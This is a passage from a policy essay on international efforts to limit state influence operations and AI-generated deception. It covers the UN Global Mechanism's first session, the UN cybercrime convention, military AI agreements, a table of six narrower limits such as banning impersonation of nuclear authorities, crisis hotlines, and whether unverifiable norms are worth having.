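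That group finished in July 2025 by agreeing to set up a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, treats the agreement as a major outcome of four years of work. The old dispute continues in the new body, where some governments think the existing norms are sufficient if states follow them and others want binding obligations. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* points out that the consensus rule in effect gives every state a veto. A single government can also block an organisation from attending without giving a reason, and governments blocked 50 of the first 92 applicants this way.

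The Mechanism held its first full session from 20 to 24 July 2026. Delegates mentioned influence operations mostly as one item in longer lists. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript of one day's debate, includes the fullest statement on the subject, from Pakistan. Its delegate argued that disinformation can start or prolong wars by distorting how each side sees the threat, and asked the Mechanism to examine this. Pakistan had fought India amid many false reports 14 months earlier. Bangladesh and Nigeria also raised disinformation.

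Nobody in that debate proposed a specific rule on it. China asked for new norms on AI and cybersecurity, data security, critical infrastructure and supply chains, but not on persuasion, even though it had sponsored both codes of conduct. Cuba wanted a binding instrument with permanent monitoring. South Korea and Portugal wanted to focus on the norms states had already accepted, and Brazil thought there was room for both if everyone agreed. A Kenyan civil society group, speaking for several others, warned that governments must not use cybersecurity to justify censorship or internet shutdowns.

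Russia still wants a treaty. NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian association that took part in preparatory talks, describes Moscow's emphasis on binding agreements and the association's own support for a UN convention on international information security. Russia also proposed improving the Mechanism's directory of contact points, the officials whom other governments can reach about a cyber incident. Western governments support the directory too, and it is one of the few points on which the two sides largely agree.

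The Mechanism's two working groups will first meet from 7 to 11 December 2026 to discuss threats to critical infrastructure and how to help states protect it. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, lists disinformation among the top concerns delegates raised, but neither group has it as a main subject.

Russia also sought content rules in a separate treaty, the UN convention against cybercrime. It started the process that led to the convention and wanted the text to cover "extremism", "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities". Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* explains that it got a treaty on hacking and fraud instead. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that by early December 2026, 96 countries had signed the convention but only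 three of the required 40 had ratified it, and the United States had not signed.

States will meet in January to consider negotiating an additional protocol. Propp sees this as another opening for Russia's efforts to control information. Russia's UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, told a Security Council briefing in August that a protocol was needed to stop terrorists from using new technologies, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. Preventing terrorism is a legitimate aim, but Russian authorities also call some peaceful opponents "terrorist" or "extremist", so the definitions would matter a great deal.

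### Do agreements on military AI cover persuasion?

The most advanced talks on military AI concern weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to spend two years working on an international instrument. Conference president Julien Thoni said it should settle which weapons the law of war forbids and which ones states may regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Most governments wanted a binding treaty, but the decision required consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused the word "negotiate", and that the final text commits states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is left open.

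The instrument will cover lethal autonomous weapons, so it would almost certainly leave out automated messaging, as the Pentagon's directive on such weapons does.

Political declarations are broader and weaker. The American-led 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy applies to military AI in general, including decision-support software. Governments that endorse it agree to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, to train staff about automation bias, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A command could reasonably apply all of this to software that writes propaganda. But the declaration doesn't forbid deception or require a person to approve a message, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it.

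A separate series of international summits on military AI has lost support among the most powerful states. China backed the call to action at The Hague in 2023 but not the more detailed blueprint in Seoul the next year. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed its declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

Nuclear weapons are the one subject on which Washington and Beijing have made a joint commitment about AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. The statement provides for no inspections or penalties, but neither leader is likely to want AI to make that decision. The commitment would still be met if a president personally decided whether to launch after a faked video or a false alarm had persuaded them that an attack was coming. Influence operations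 could exploit this gap, so protecting the decision would also require rules about the information that reaches the president.

### Six narrower limits

States could leave the general argument about propaganda aside and limit particular acts.

| Possible limit | Can states define it? | Can others detect a breach? | Is there a mutual interest? | Risk to free expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impersonation of commanders or nuclear authorities | Yes for nuclear orders; harder for battlefield ruses | The fake often, its maker seldom | Strong for nuclear orders; weak for commanders in war | Low if satire is exempt |
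| No interference with warning systems | Yes for sensors and data links; poorly for public news feeds | Often, by the operators | Strong between nuclear rivals in peacetime | Very low |
| No false humanitarian messages | Fairly well, if limited to instructions about safety and aid | Often, by people on the spot | Moderate | Moderate |
| Crisis hotlines for suspected fakes | Yes | Yes, because an unanswered call is obvious | Strong | Very low |
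| Human approval of campaigns | Poorly | Almost never | Moderate | Very low |
| Disclosure of state sponsorship | Fairly well for direct orders and payments | Sometimes, often years later | Weak | Moderate |

The case for banning impersonation is clearest when the person impersonated can order or announce the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2008, during the attacks in Mumbai, a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, with war. The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* reported that Pakistan put its air force on high alert. The caller didn't need AI, but a cloned voice would make such a call easier, and all nuclear-armed governments have reason to fear one. Armies will want to keep the option of impersonating ordinary commanders in war, when a fake order to enemy troops is usually a lawful ruse. A workable rule would therefore protect nuclear authorities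 at all times and other commanders only in peacetime. It would also need an exception for obvious satire, so that governments couldn't use it against comedians.

A promise not to interfere with warning systems has a precedent in a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each agreed to notify the other at once if it detected signs of interference with its missile warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. The United States and Russia could extend this agreement to cover false data fed into the software that analyses a satellite's signals. Public sources would be harder to protect, because no treaty could clear every false post from the news feeds that warning officers also read. A country fighting for survival also may not accept a rule that suits two nuclear rivals. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck Russian early warning radars, which are part of Russia's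 nuclear defences but which Ukraine had military reasons to attack.

False humanitarian messages include invented evacuation routes, aid deliveries and ceasefires. The law of war already forbids some of them, so an agreement would mostly clarify the existing ban and extend it to crises short of war. Aid workers can often check whether a road is open or a food convoy exists. The rule should cover only statements the sender knew to be false, because an honest warning can become wrong within an hour. Both sides gain if civilians believe real warnings, though a besieging army may sometimes gain more from panic. The main danger to free expression is that the rule could be widened from instructions to reports, since a government that could suppress "false humanitarian information" would soon use that power against journalists who count the dead.

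Requiring human approval of campaigns is attractive in principle but would be nearly useless in a treaty. An officer could satisfy the requirement by approving a single message, a template or a month-long campaign, and foreign inspectors could not tell from a published post whether anyone had approved it. An army could show them approval records, but it could have written those records afterwards. A national rule makes much more sense, because a parliament or an inspector general can question the officers and examine the software.

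A disclosure rule would let audiences know when a foreign state had ordered or paid for what they are reading, without stopping anyone from publishing it. Russia is unlikely to accept such a rule, since its imitation news sites only work if readers don't know who runs them, and Western governments would worry about exposing journalists or activists they fund in repressive countries. Disclosure laws can also harm free expression at home. Russia has used its "foreign agent" label since 2012 to burden independent media and charities. An international rule would be safer if it required governments to label their own messages and placed no duty on recipients of foreign money.

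### Hotlines and other ways to calm a crisis

Governments can use a hotline before they know who made a video. If the video appears to show a rival's missiles leaving their shelters, the government that sees it can ask the rival whether the movement is real, and both sides can compare what they know.

Washington and Moscow set up their direct link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled. The link carried text, which gave both sides time to translate and think. Text over an encrypted line is also harder to imitate than a voice on the telephone. During the Six-Day War in June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Soviet leaders why American carrier aircraft were heading towards the USS *Liberty*, an American ship under attack off Egypt. Without the message, Moscow might have thought that the United States was joining the war. India and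 Pakistan ended their fighting in May 2025 after their directors of military operations spoke on the telephone.

A rival may still lie or not answer. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary. The line also needs authentication, or it becomes another channel for hoaxes like the one that reached Zardari. Governments could agree in peacetime on codes, who must be available at night, and a short form for reporting suspected fakes. Two militaries could rehearse this with an invented video at very little cost.

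EU Cyber Direct thinks the UN directory could become a working tool for crisis communication, and considers this one of the Mechanism's more plausible early results. A directory for computer emergencies would need different people on it to handle a fake order or a false report of an attack, since a ransomware specialist probably can't speak for the missile forces. The UN list would be more useful to governments that have no direct military line to each other, which is the better option for nuclear rivals.

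Other confidence-building measures need no treaty. A state can publish its rules on covert influence, announce exercises that might look alarming online, and correct its own false statements quickly, as the 1936 convention required. A rival that has advance notice of an exercise can check frightening posts against it.

### Are norms worth having if nobody can verify them?

In the July debate, delegates disagreed about how much voluntary norms achieve. Malawi's delegate valued them for building confidence between states, and the Dutch delegate argued that even non-binding norms create mutual expectations. Cuba's delegate replied, in effect, that they depend entirely on political will. The delegate from Vanuatu, which supports the existing norms, asked how anyone could know whether states were keeping them.

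The best argument for unverified norms is that a published promise gives an officer or a lawyer grounds to object before an operation starts, and gives allies a shared standard for judging the operation if it comes to light. Some evidence from cyber espionage supports this. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking to help their own companies. There were no inspectors, but the security company FireEye counted far fewer intrusions by Chinese groups the following year. The decline had begun before the agreement, however, and American threats of sanctions and changes inside the PLA probably contributed. The agreement may have helped for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

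The best argument against arms control agreements is that they restrain whoever is most likely to be caught. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme. Influence operations are easier to hide than a biological weapons factory. A democracy's covert campaigns are also more likely to be exposed, as the vaccine posts were, so it faces a higher *p* in the earlier calculation for the same act. An agreement can therefore restrain an open society much more than its rival.

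That argument is persuasive when applied to a broad ban on covert influence, but much less so for limits worth keeping even if the other side cheated. A democracy gives up very little by refusing to forge nuclear orders, attack warning systems in peacetime or send civilians false evacuation instructions. A rival's breach would not be a good reason to do the same, because each of these acts could be disastrous for both countries. Disclosing sponsorship is a harder choice, because a government that labels all its messages loses some influence that its rival keeps. The experiments suggest the loss may be small, since covert messages have changed few minds outside controlled surveys.
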